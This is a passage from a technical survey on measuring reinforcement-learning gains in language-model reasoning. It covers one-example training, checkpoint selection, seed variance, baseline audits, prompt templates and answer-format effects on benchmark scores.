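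Wu and colleagues also trained the models on logic puzzles. On a mixed set of 35 puzzle types, the full training set raised Qwen2.5-7B from 1.5% to 42.6%, but training on one chosen puzzle left it at 0.8%. When the model could sometimes solve the training puzzle before training, it improved on other puzzles of that type but not on different types. They conclude that one-problem training works mainly where the model already has the ability, which they measure by pass@k. This would also explain why the Llama models in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* needed at least 512 problems to improve meaningfully on new ones. *Prompt replay* (2026) warns researchers against relying on the Qwen2.5-Math models, because their easy gains often fail to carry over to other models.

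#### A synthetic problem and a fixed stopping point

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, designed a training problem instead of picking one from a collection. Strong language models wrote about 500 candidate problems combining physics, chemistry and biology, and another model listed the mathematical skills that each required. The problem requiring the broadest range of skills is to calculate how many photons of a given wavelength would break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA, and its answer is 2.

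They trained Qwen2.5-7B on this problem for 140 steps, a stopping point they took from earlier work, and then evaluated it. They ran the training three times, while Wang and colleagues' tables don't indicate any repeated runs. The three runs averaged 71.7% on MATH-500 with a spread of 0.3 points, compared with 73.0% after training on about 8,000 MATH problems. On AIME 2025, the runs averaged 10.0% with a spread of 4.7 points, so a single run could have shown almost any gain that a typical paper reports.

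Stopping at a fixed step also exposes failures that checkpoint selection can hide. When Li and colleagues trained a model on a single geometry problem, one of seven ordinary mathematics problems they tried, its MATH-500 score fell from 54.8% to 26.6%, and it scored 0% on both AIME contests. If they had picked the best checkpoint instead, they could have reported one from before the collapse.

Li and colleagues still reused some benchmark results when choosing the ordinary problems. They scored each problem by how closely its rewards followed the average during an earlier training run. They then settled on a value of 0.6 by comparing models trained on problems with different scores, using the same benchmark results that they later reported. This involved far fewer comparisons than a search over 100 checkpoints, so it probably inflated the results less. It does not apply directly to the DNA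 problem, which they selected for its range of skills.

The baseline is the larger uncertainty in this study. Li and colleagues report that the untrained model scored 4.7% on a random sample of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, but 30.3% on the full test. The sample has more than a thousand questions, so chance cannot explain the difference. Most questions have ten options, and 4.7% is below what guessing would score, which suggests that many answers were missing or unreadable. Training on the DNA problem raised the score by 33.7 points on the sample but only 7.3 on the full test.

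The comparison with the 8,000 MATH problems has a similar weakness. Over all eight benchmarks, the model trained on the DNA problem scores 28.2% and the model trained on the MATH problems scores 24.6%. On the five benchmarks with open-ended answers, the DNA-trained model scores slightly lower, 29.4% to 29.7%, so its overall lead comes from the multiple-choice tests. One of these, GPQA Diamond, has four options per question, and the two models score 20.3% and 11.9%, both below the 25% expected from guessing.

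Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on Wang and colleagues' wind-pressure problem. The trained model scored 29.7% on the full MMLU-Pro, slightly below the untrained model. The two papers also report different baselines. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training, Li and colleagues report 68.6% on MATH-500 and 27.2% on Minerva, while Wang and colleagues report 51.0% and 11.0%. Training on the DNA problem raised the higher MATH-500 baseline by only 3.4 points.

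Training on the DNA problem alone also did not match training on a full set for OctoThinker-8B, a version of Llama with extra training on long reasoning. It raised the MATH-500 score from 8.6% to 14.0%, while training on the 8,000 MATH problems raised it to 73.0%. The low starting score left ample room for gains from format correction, but one problem was not enough to correct the format.

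## Choosing the best checkpoint on the test benchmark

In their one-example studies, Wang and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best benchmark average, while Li and colleagues stopped at a fixed step. The choice of rule can change the result of a single training run by several points. Part of that difference is selection bias, and the rest reflects real changes in the model's accuracy, which can rise and then fall during training.

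### Four rules on one training curve

An invented example shows the two parts separately. A researcher trains a model for 800 steps and saves a checkpoint every 100. The test set has 30 problems, with eight answers sampled for each, so its scores have about 2 points of sampling noise. Scores on a larger validation set from the same source have about 1 point. The untrained model has a population accuracy of 22.0%, and for simplicity its test score is also 22.0%.

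| Step | Population accuracy | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.0 | 23.1 | 25.2 |
| 200 | 28.0 | 29.0 | 26.9 |
| 300 | 31.0 | 30.2 | 32.4 |
| 400 | 32.0 | 32.9 | 32.6 |
| 500 | 32.5 | 31.6 | 36.1 |
| 600 | 32.5 | 33.8 | 31.7 |
| 700 | 31.5 | 31.0 | 33.2 |
| 800 | 29.0 | 28.4 | 28.3 |

The researcher sees only the last two columns. The fixed budget in the next table is 400 steps, which the researcher set before training.

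| Rule | Step | Test score | Population accuracy | Reported gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | 800 | 28.3 | 29.0 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Fixed budget | 400 | 32.6 | 32.0 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| Best on validation set | 600 | 31.7 | 32.5 | 9.7 | 10.5 |
| Best on test set | 500 | 36.1 | 32.5 | 14.1 | 10.5 |

Choosing the checkpoint with the best test score yields a model as good as the one chosen on the validation set, but it overstates the gain by 3.6 points. The other three rules don't use test scores to choose a checkpoint, so the errors in those scores average out to zero over many runs. The last checkpoint is a worse model, although its score is unbiased.

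Let $s(c)$ be the test score of checkpoint $c$, $p(c)$ its population accuracy and $\varepsilon(c)$ the error. If $c^*$ is the best checkpoint on the test set and $c_T$ is the last one, then

$$s(c^*)-s(c_T)=\big[p(c^*)-p(c_T)\big]+\big[\varepsilon(c^*)-\varepsilon(c_T)\big].$$

In the example, the 7.8-point difference consists of 3.5 points of real decline after step 500 and 4.3 points of error. The two test scores alone cannot separate these parts. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* isolates the real decline by choosing a checkpoint on validation examples and comparing it with the last checkpoint on other items. It also notes that one selection rule can beat another and still do worse than keeping the last checkpoint.

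### Twenty-four runs under three rules

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* measures how much the rule matters in practice. Its method, belief-shift branching, starts new continuations of a solution at the step where the model's expected answer changes most. The probe version finds this step by prompting the model for an answer partway through, and the lens version finds it from the model's internal activations. The paper compares both with two baselines, one that branches at the midpoint and one that branches where the wording is most uncertain. It covers 24 runs, one for each combination of three models, two subjects and four methods, and evaluates each run on the reported benchmarks every 20 training steps.

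The paper reports the checkpoint with the best average over the benchmarks. Choosing the best checkpoint for each benchmark separately adds another 0.52 points on average. Compared with using the same fixed budget for all four methods, choosing the best-average checkpoint adds 1.98 points for the baselines and 1.71 for the new method. The paper's wording is ambiguous, and these two figures may instead describe choosing a checkpoint for each benchmark, in which case choosing the best-average checkpoint adds about 1.5 and 1.2 points.

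Chance alone could produce differences of this size. The mathematics average covers 674 problems from OlympiadBench and 500 from Omni-MATH, another olympiad collection, with one answer per problem. It also covers 30 AIME problems with 16 answers each. If the within-problem variance is 0.10, the average has a standard error of 0.79 points. The best of 20 equally good checkpoints would then score about 1.5 points higher than a checkpoint chosen in advance.

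Some of the difference may also be real. On OLMo-3-7B mathematics, the midpoint baseline ran for 460 steps and scored best at step 440, but the probe run ended at step 340. Comparing both runs over the same number of steps therefore means stopping at least 100 steps before the baseline's best result. There were also 23 baseline evaluations to choose from, compared with 17 for the probe.

Selecting the best checkpoint raised the baselines' scores slightly more than the new method's, so it cannot explain the new method's lead. But a gain measured against the untrained model would include the full 1.7 to 2 points added by selection.

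Several small leads did change with the rule:

- On OLMo mathematics, the probe led the lens by 23.3% to 22.2%. At the fixed budget both scored 21.2%, with the lens ahead before rounding.
- On Qwen3-4B code, the probe led with 32.2%, and all four methods were within 0.8 points of each other. At the fixed budget, branching on uncertain wording came first.
- Second place on Qwen3-4B mathematics, where two methods had tied at 28.7%, also depended on the rule. So did second and third place on Nemotron-9B code, where the scores had been 64.0% and 62.9%.

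These margins are at most 1.1 points, about one standard error of the difference between two mathematics averages. One of the two belief-shift versions led every mathematics average under all three rules. It had led the strongest baseline by 4.2 points on Nemotron, 2.6 on OLMo and 0.9 on Qwen3-4B. The probe led on every difficulty level of OLMo code under both peak-picking rules but not at the fixed budget.

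### Real changes and overtraining

A model can also deteriorate quickly near the end of a run. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The checkpoint with the best validation score, at step 460, succeeded in 87.4% of attempts at 128 unseen games. The last checkpoint, at step 500, succeeded in 81.1%. Each figure averages 16 rounds of play and has a standard error of 0.4 points. Test results played no part in choosing the checkpoint, so selection on the test set cannot explain the 6.3-point drop. But on WebShop, a simulated shopping task, a smaller model scored 61.2% at its validation peak and 61.9% at the end.

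Reporting every method at its last checkpoint can therefore be unfair to a baseline that deteriorates late. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) instead chooses each method's checkpoint on validation tasks, so that an unstable baseline is judged on its better period. It uses the benchmark scores only for the final report.

Training success is a poor guide to when to stop training. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 epochs (passes through the data). Training success and MATH-500 accuracy rose together for the first five epochs. Training success then rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while MATH-500 accuracy stayed near 72%. By the end, the model was solving 64.3% of the training problems in at least seven of eight attempts, up from 16.0%, so most updates went to problems it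 had almost mastered. In Wang and colleagues' one-example runs, by contrast, benchmark scores kept rising after training accuracy had levelled off.

Checkpoints on a plateau are about equally good, so which one scores highest is mostly luck. Suppose a researcher samples one answer to each MATH-500 problem after each of the last 15 epochs. If true accuracy stays at 72% and the within-problem variance is 0.10, the best of the 15 scores would be about 74.5%.

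The stopping point can also affect one measure much more than another. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, but pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A researcher who picks the checkpoint with the highest pass@1 may lose several points of pass@256 for a gain too small to distinguish from noise.

Chen and colleagues explain this with the formula for a problem that the model solves with probability $p$:

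$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

The slope of pass@$k$ with respect to a problem's success rate $p$ is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, which is almost zero for large $k$ once $p$ is moderately large. At $p=1/8$, pass@256 is already practically 100%, so more training on that problem can barely raise it. It still concentrates the model's probability on fewer ways of solving problems, which can make rare solutions to other problems disappear. They conclude that even one success in eight attempts means a problem has nothing more to add to pass@256. That is slightly too strong, because a problem with $p=0.01$ produces a success in eight attempts about 8% of the time, even though its pass@256 is only 92%.

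### Selection problems inside the test set

In *ReSI-Math*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads text and images, on three problems in succession. They saved a checkpoint every 50 steps for up to 700 steps per problem, chose among the checkpoints by accuracy on 192 other problems, and started each new stage from the chosen one. Half of the 192 problems came from MATH-500 and half from We-Math, a set of 1,740 problems with diagrams. They also reported results on both full sets, which include the problems used to choose checkpoints, so they re-scored their models on the remaining 404 problems in MATH-500 and 1,644 in We-Math. The last row below is calculated from the paper's counts.

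| Model and problems | MATH-500 | We-Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, all problems | 85.8 | 71.6 | 78.7 |
| Chosen checkpoint, all problems | 86.8 | 73.5 | 80.2 |
| Chosen checkpoint, without the 192 | 86.9 | 73.7 | 80.3 |

The chosen checkpoint scores slightly higher without the 192 problems used to select it, but this does not prove that its gain is free of selection bias, because those problems may be harder than the rest. The relevant comparison is with the untrained model on the remaining problems.

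The scores on the full benchmarks limit how much of the gain selection could explain. On We-Math, the chosen checkpoint solves 33 more problems than the untrained model. For the whole gain to come from the selection problems, the untrained model would have to solve only 34 of those 96, or 35%, although it solves 71.6% of the full set. Most of the gain must therefore come from other problems. On MATH-500, the chosen checkpoint solves only five more problems. The whole gain would come from the selection problems if the untrained model solved 78 of those 96, or 81%, which is quite possible for a model that solves 85.8% of the full set.

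The small overlap also limits the bias. With one answer per problem and the same within-problem variance, choosing the best of 14 equally good checkpoints would inflate the score on the selection problems by about 3.9 points. Those problems make up 19% of MATH-500 and 6% of We-Math, so the scores on the full benchmarks would rise by about 0.7 and 0.2 points. Their average would rise by 0.5 points, a third of the reported gain of 1.45.

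A later run in the same paper shows the pattern that selection bias would produce. Cui and colleagues trained the chosen checkpoint again on the first problem for 200 steps. The average fell by 3.1 points on the selection problems but by only 1.4 points on the rest. With 192 selection problems, this difference could also be chance. On the two benchmarks not used for selection, the gains over the untrained model are small, at one more AIME problem out of 30 and 0.9 points on OlympiadBench.

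### Selecting without the test set

A researcher can also choose a checkpoint from records that training already produces. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, judge each checkpoint by the model's recent success on the questions it found most uncertain. For an answer $a$ of $T$ tokens to question $q$, they measure uncertainty as

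$$u(a)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(a_t\mid a_{<t},q),$$

which is high when the model gave low probability to the words it wrote. The method has four steps:

1. Collect the questions from the 100 training steps before the checkpoint, with eight answers to each.
2. Average the uncertainty of each question's answers.
3. Keep the most uncertain few percent of the questions.
4. Score the checkpoint by the average reward on those questions, and choose the checkpoint with the highest score.

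They trained three models with at most about a billion parameters for 1,000 steps on each of three datasets, using three seeds, and chose among ten checkpoints per run. For comparison, they chose by average training reward, reward on the highest-scoring questions, or reward on a validation set, or took the last checkpoint. The table averages the test accuracy of the chosen checkpoints over the twelve combinations of model and benchmark.

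| Training data | Uncertain questions | Validation reward | Training reward | Highest-reward questions | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.2 | 18.4 | 18.0 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 20.8 | 18.2 | 18.8 | 19.0 | 19.3 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 19.6 | 18.8 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 18.4 |

With DeepScaleR training, validation reward found the best checkpoint in none of the twelve comparisons, while the uncertainty method found it in nine. Nguyen and colleagues did not test why. A mismatch in subject is an unlikely cause. DeepScaleR's competition problems resemble the benchmarks more than GSM8K's grade-school problems do, yet validation reward found the best checkpoint in four of twelve comparisons after GSM8K training. The DeepScaleR problems may have been too hard for such small models, leaving few correct answers for comparing checkpoints.

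The result could also be due to chance. If five equally good rules competed in twelve independent comparisons, a given rule would win none about 7% of the time. The actual comparisons are not independent, because each chosen checkpoint is scored on four benchmarks, so winning none is more likely than that. Validation reward trailed the last checkpoint by 1.1 points on average, with a standard error of roughly 0.6 based on the spread between seeds. Almost two thirds of the uncertainty method's lead over validation reward came from AMC, where one problem is worth at least 2 points.

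Nguyen and colleagues also tuned the uncertainty method on a test set, choosing the percentage of questions to keep for each model and training set by accuracy on MATH-500. The other three benchmarks give a cleaner comparison because they were not used to make this choice. The method would not work in one-example training, where every question in the log is the same.

A validation set needs enough checked answers to be useful. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulated choosing among nine checkpoints in each of 39 runs. The table shows how much less accurate the chosen checkpoint is than the best of the nine when the researcher checks the same number of answers from each.

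| Answers checked in total | Answers per checkpoint | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 7 | 6.8 |
| 256 | 28 | 2.0 |
| 1,024 | 113 | 0.7 |

A validation set that is too small leads to a worse model, but it does not inflate the test score. In few-example RL, the validation problems also affect the claim about how few examples are needed. A researcher who trains on one problem and uses 300 others to choose a checkpoint has used 301 problems with known answers.

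*ThinkBit* (2026), which concerns compressed language models, compares two candidate models at a time on 313 MATH training problems that are not in MATH-500, with four answers per problem. It keeps the higher-scoring model only if a paired test gives $p<0.05$, and otherwise keeps the smaller one. In four of its seven decisions, the scores differed by 4 to 6 points and the difference was significant. In the other three, they differed by at most 1.2 points and the difference was not significant. The MATH-500 results were consistent with all seven decisions. An RL researcher could likewise use the fixed-budget checkpoint by default and choose another only when its validation scores are clearly better.

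## Re-running published gains with more seeds and fair baselines

If lucky answers raised a published checkpoint's score, it should score lower when someone samples new answers from it. This check needs no training, so anyone can run it if the model's weights are public. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran it on a range of reasoning models and found that several published gains shrank or disappeared. Other researchers have checked the baselines that papers use to measure gains and found many of them too low.

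### Twenty evaluations of each model

Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated nine models 20 times each on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500, changing only the evaluation seed. On the two small contests, a single model's scores varied by 5 to 15 points. They call this spread a standard deviation, but it is more likely the range from a model's lowest score to its highest. The standard deviations they list for AIME 2024 are mostly between 3 and 6 points. The highest and lowest of 20 normal draws are 3.7 standard deviations apart on average, so a standard deviation of 4 points would give a range of about 15 points.

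Averaging reduces this noise, and they recommend at least ten evaluations on sets of this size. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the mean of ten evaluations has a standard error of 1.6 points, and the difference between two such means has a standard error of 2.2 points. A gain of less than about 4.5 points on one AIME contest is still within two standard errors of zero.

The same model also scored differently on different computers. Across five computing clusters, the average AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points for one small model and up to 6 for a larger one. Chance could explain much of this variation. If each average covers ten evaluations with a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest and lowest of five averages would typically differ by 4.4 points even on identical machines. Two evaluation programs gave one model the same score, 26.6%, but gave another model 22.2% and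 17.7%. With only three seeds per program, that 4.5-point gap is less than two standard errors.

### Which trained models beat their base

For the main comparison, Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated all the models with the same program on the same type of machine. They averaged ten evaluations on AIME and AMC and three on the larger benchmarks. The table shows the gains of the RL-trained models over their starting models on two AIME contests. If $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the standard deviations before and after training, the standard error of a gain is $\sqrt{(s_0^2+s_1^2)/10}$, which covers only the noise from sampling answers.

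| Trained model | Starting model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | R1-Distill 1.5B | 0.2 ± 2.4 | −1.0 ± 2.1 |
| Open-RS2 | R1-Distill 1.5B | 2.6 ± 2.9 | 0.4 ± 2.4 |
| Open-RS3 | R1-Distill 1.5B | 1.0 ± 2.1 | 2.4 ± 2.6 |
| II-Thought | R1-Distill 1.5B | 3.3 ± 2.4 | 1.7 ± 2.1 |
| STILL-3 | R1-Distill 1.5B | 6.0 ± 2.3 | 1.7 ± 2.6 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill 1.5B | 7.6 ± 2.0 | 4.7 ± 2.0 |
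| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill 1.5B | 8.3 ± 2.6 | 8.0 ± 2.1 |
| Oat-Zero 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 4.7 ± 1.5 | 1.0 ± 1.4 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 2.0 ± 2.0 | 2.0 ± 1.6 |
| Oat-Zero 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7.3 ± 1.6 | 0.1 ± 1.5 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10.0 ± 1.6 | −0.9 ± 1.6 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7 ± 1.2 | 4.3 ± 0.9 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4 ± 1.4 | 15.7 ± 0.9 |

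The reported gains for Open-RS were 10 to 15 points on AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench. In the re-evaluation, none of the three Open-RS models improved on either AIME contest by more than one standard error, and their OlympiadBench scores were within 1.3 points of the starting model's. DeepScaleR started from the same model and gained about 8 points on each AIME contest, 4.7 on AMC and 2.9 on MATH-500.

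Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that most RL training on top of the distilled model brings no meaningful gain, which is too severe for some of the models. They illustrate this by showing that the improvements fall within the spread of single evaluations of the starting model. That is a fair test of a score from one evaluation, but an average of ten evaluations is about three times as precise. Judging by the standard errors in the table, STILL-3 and FastCuRL also improved on AIME 2024. Both gains are measured against the same baseline, which has a standard error of 1.5 points, so a baseline score that was low by chance would inflate both.

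The models trained from Qwen's base models improved more clearly. On MATH-500, Oat-Zero raised the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model from 51.7% to 73.5% and the 7-billion-parameter one from 64.3% to 79.4%. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned versions scored higher, at 74.7% and 82.9%. The re-evaluation therefore shows that RL gains depend heavily on the starting model, not that they are illusory in general.

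### Gains on two exams

Hochlehnert and colleagues also argue that RL-trained models overfit, because their scores drop sharply from AIME 2024 to AIME 2025. Raw scores can't support this claim, since models without RL training also score lower on AIME 2025. The base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B falls from 20.7% to 8.7%, and OpenThinker2, which learned from written solutions instead of rewards, falls from 53.0% to 41.0%.

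Comparing gains is a fairer test, and by this measure some RL-trained models improve much less on the newer exam, while others improve about as much on both. LIMR's gain is 10.9 points smaller on the newer exam, with a standard error of 2.3 for the sampled answers, and Oat-Zero 7B's is 7.2 points smaller, with a standard error of 2.1. DeepScaleR's gain shrinks by only 0.3 points and Open Reasoner Zero's by 0.7.

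A gain that appears only on the older exam has several possible causes:

- **Reuse.** Researchers developed these models while AIME 2024 was the standard benchmark, so they may have kept the recipes and checkpoints that happened to suit its 30 problems.
- **Contamination.** Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math in September 2024, after the 2024 contest and before the 2025 one. Only the older problems could have been in its training data, and RL may have made the model better at recalling them. Separate evidence suggests that Qwen models memorised some benchmarks.
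- **Difficulty.** The newer exam was harder for these models, and the same improvement in skill may produce fewer additional correct answers on harder problems.
- **The draw of problems.** Thirty problems may happen to contain more or fewer of the kinds that training helps with.

Hochlehnert and colleagues sampled new answers, so LIMR's 10 points can't come from answers that happened to be lucky when its developers chose the checkpoint. Reusing those 30 problems could still have favoured a model that is truly better on them than on similar ones.

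Difficulty could account for roughly 4.8 points of the 10.9-point shortfall, if training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on both exams. LIMR raised the 2024 score from 20.7% to 30.7%, which multiplies the odds by 1.70. Applying that factor to the 2025 baseline of 8.7% gives 13.9%, a gain of 5.2 points, compared with 10 points on the 2024 exam. The remaining 6.1 points of the shortfall would be unexplained.

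Chance differences in the problems on each exam could explain the rest. If the effect of training varies from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the choice of problems alone gives the average gain on 30 problems a standard error of $25/\sqrt{30}=4.6$ points. The difference between the gains on two exams then has a standard error of 6.5 points. With the noise from sampling answers included, LIMR's shortfall of 10.9 points would be only 1.6 standard errors, and it is the largest of thirteen. The 25-point standard deviation is an assumption, but researchers could estimate the true value from the outputs that Hochlehnert and colleagues released.

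DeepScaleR's developers also evaluated on AIME 2024, so using that exam during development does not by itself make a gain disappear on the next year's exam. To distinguish reuse from contamination, a researcher could test on contests that were public before the base model was trained but that nobody used while developing the RL method. If the gain appears on those contests but not on newer ones of similar difficulty, that would suggest contamination.

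### The audit of seven baselines

In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published an essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, about seven widely shared RL papers. They compared each paper's score for the model before RL training with the figure in the model's official release or in Hochlehnert and colleagues' re-evaluation, without running any models themselves. In most of the papers, the reported baseline was much lower than that figure, and in several, even the score after training was lower.

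Baobao Algorithm Notes' summary of the essay *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?* lists the complaint against each of the seven papers. Answer format was a problem in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* and *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. Wang and colleagues' one-example study, *Reinforcing General Reasoners without Verifiers* and *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization* used temperatures that were too low for the models. *Spurious Rewards*, which trains models with random or wrong rewards, and *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* reported baselines below scores that others had measured.

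The table shows how much the measured gains on MATH-500 depend on the choice of baseline. The corrected baselines are Hochlehnert and colleagues' scores, and the last column subtracts them from the post-training scores that the papers reported. The figures for *Spurious Rewards* are rounded.

| Training | Reported baseline | Corrected baseline | After training | Reported gain | Gain over corrected baseline |
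|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Spurious Rewards*, correct answers rewarded | 49 | 64 | 78 | 29 | 14 |
| *Spurious Rewards*, random reward | 49 | 64 | 70 | 21 | 6 |
| *Spurious Rewards*, any boxed answer rewarded | 49 | 64 | 65 | 16 | 1 |
| One training example | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 | 37.6 | 21.9 |

The first three rows are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the last is for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The corrected baseline in the last row is uncertain because its three evaluations had a standard deviation of 5.5 points. Independently sampling answers to 500 problems would give a standard deviation of at most 2.2 points, so something besides sampling probably differed between the evaluations.

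#### Objections and replies

The subtraction in the last column mixes two evaluation procedures, as a reader pointed out in the discussion of the essay. A better procedure might raise every model's score by 15 points, trained or not, without changing the gains. The reader proposed evaluating the untrained and trained models in the same way. The essay's three authors agreed that this would be ideal, but replied that as far as they knew the papers had not released their trained models. They also accepted the reader's milder conclusion that the seven papers gave too little evidence for confidence in their claims.

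The reader had also found the baseline of 49% plausible because Alibaba's report gives 55.4% for the untrained model with four worked examples in the prompt. But that figure is for the full MATH test set, not MATH-500. The papers on SimpleRL-Zoo and Absolute Zero, another RL method, report 63.6% and 64.8% on MATH-500 for the same model, close to the corrected baseline.

In the one-example study, a better procedure would probably help the untrained model more than the trained one, because only the untrained model often failed to finish with a boxed answer. This supports the complaint about the baseline but would not explain most of the 21.9 points in the last column.

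A low baseline is also not always a mistake. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) measured a lower score for the untrained Qwen3 than Alibaba published. It notes that a difference in procedure does not prove that either study made an error, and it includes a script that reproduces its figures. The dispute is over whether a gain measured under one procedure counts as an improvement in reasoning. Chandak and colleagues argue that if better prompts and decoding settings can produce the same increase without changing the weights, RL has not been shown to add reasoning ability.

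*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a June 2025 post by the *Spurious Rewards* team, reports that the team's results held under several prompts. The post is not framed as a reply to the essay, but it also reports that the untrained model reacts strongly to its prompt, which supports part of the criticism.

### How a prompt lowers a baseline

A chat template puts the question between markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins, often with an instruction about the answer format. Instruction tuning teaches a model to reply in this layout and then stop. A base model has learned to continue text, so it may repeat itself or start a new question until it reaches the length limit, and the checking program then finds no final answer. RL under the same template rewards responses that finish properly, so the trained model adapts to the layout, while the layout still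 lowers the baseline's score.

The effect of the prompt template depends on the model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 base models reason well without a template. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored best with a mathematics prompt inside their own template and lost accuracy without a template. Using the same prompt for every model can therefore be unfair to some of them.

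In Spurious Rewards, adding meaningless placeholder text to each question raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with no further training, by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. This prompt scored higher than the others tested, including the one from the standardised re-evaluation. Adding a sentence that proposed solving the problem in Python raised the score by 15.0 points, and by 24.2 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The placeholder text contains no mathematics, so the model must already have been able to solve the additional problems.

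Choosing the baseline's prompt by its benchmark score would inflate that score and understate the gain, so researchers should choose each model's prompt using other problems.

### Strict and lenient readings of the same answers

Scoring the same responses both strictly and leniently isolates the effect of where a model writes its answer, whereas changing the prompt also changes the answers. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, scored responses both ways for models they trained with GRPO for 100 steps and tested on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K. The prompt asked for the final answer after four hash signs. Strict scoring accepted only a number in that position, while lenient scoring used the last number in the response if there was no number there.

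Let $\gamma$ be a model's lenient score minus its strict score. The strict gain then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{strict}}=(\gamma_{\text{before}}-\gamma_{\text{after}})+\Delta_{\text{lenient}}.$$

The first part is the gain from putting answers where the strict parser can extract them, and the second is the gain that remains under the lenient parser.

| Model and prompt | Strict score before | Strict score after | Gain from answer position | Lenient gain |
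|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, default prompt | 11.1 | 75.4 | 59.7 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, reworded prompt | 54.4 | 74.5 | 16.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, one worked example | 55.5 | 72.3 | 13.1 | 3.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, default prompt | 10.2 | 41.5 | 26.2 | 5.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, default prompt | 65.6 | 85.4 | 15.8 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, default prompt | 77.7 | 91.6 | 14.1 | −0.2 |

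Under the default prompt, the smallest Qwen model gains 64 points with strict scoring but fewer than five with lenient scoring, which takes the last number in a response as the answer. Rewording the prompt raises the untrained model's strict score by 43 points and hardly changes the lenient gain. The lenient gains are small, but for most models they are larger than the sampling of test problems would explain. Lenient scoring can also be wrong, because the last number is not always the model's answer. Human readers checked three settings and also found that strict scores had risen more than the number of correct answers.

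Training can also cause a grader to miss the trained model's answers. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to put its answers in a box, then asked it to put them after hash signs instead. Before training, 95% of its responses used the hash format. After training, that share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points with four of the five seeds, because the model kept using the box. A test that accepts only the hash format would then understate what the trained model can do.

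### Answer format outside mathematics

Papers often cite gains in subjects that the training rewards did not cover as evidence of better reasoning. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measures how much of such a gain comes from answer format. Lyu generated answers from released base models and their released RL-trained versions, so the study needed no RL training. Lyu scored the answers with answer-reading programs copied from public repositories, then scored them again with one program that accepts a clearly stated answer in the box or in the text. The format gain is the difference between the gains under the two scorings.

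On a question about average speed, Qwen2.5-7B ended by stating in plain text that the answer was B, while its RL-trained version put B in a box. Both were right, but a program that reads only boxes marked only the trained model correct. Over 500 science questions from ARC-Challenge, that program measured a gain of 30.6 points, while Lyu's program measured 9.8 on the same outputs. A third program, which also extracts letters from the text, measured 1.0. The third program detected some base-model answers that Lyu's program missed, so even 9.8 points is probably too high.

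Lyu pooled 46 comparisons on ARC-Challenge and two broader multiple-choice tests, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The comparisons cover four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models from the SimpleRL project. The average gain was 22.5 points with the copied programs and 4.0 points with the common reader. The format gain was 82% of the total, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 87%. When language models read a sample of the responses without being told which model had written them, the figure was 77%.

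The 46 comparisons are those in which the reported gain was clearly positive and the common reader could extract enough answers from both models. Including every comparison with a non-zero gain lowers the share to 75%. Separately, asking for a boxed answer in the prompt lowers the share to 79%, because the base models then box their answers more often.

Lyu did not reproduce the evaluations in the original papers, so the 82% is not an estimate for any published gain. It also may not apply to larger models. In a 32-billion-parameter pair trained by a different method, the format share was 2%, with an interval of −19% to 20%. The base model in that pair already boxed nearly every answer when asked.

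On MATH-500 and GSM8K, scoring only boxed answers produced almost no gain from formatting, because the base and trained models both boxed about 96% of the answers that the shared extractor could find. On multiple-choice tests, the base models usually answered, but outside the box. A more lenient extractor can't recover an answer that the model never wrote, so researchers also need a prompt and a length limit that let the model finish.

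### Later comparisons under matched conditions
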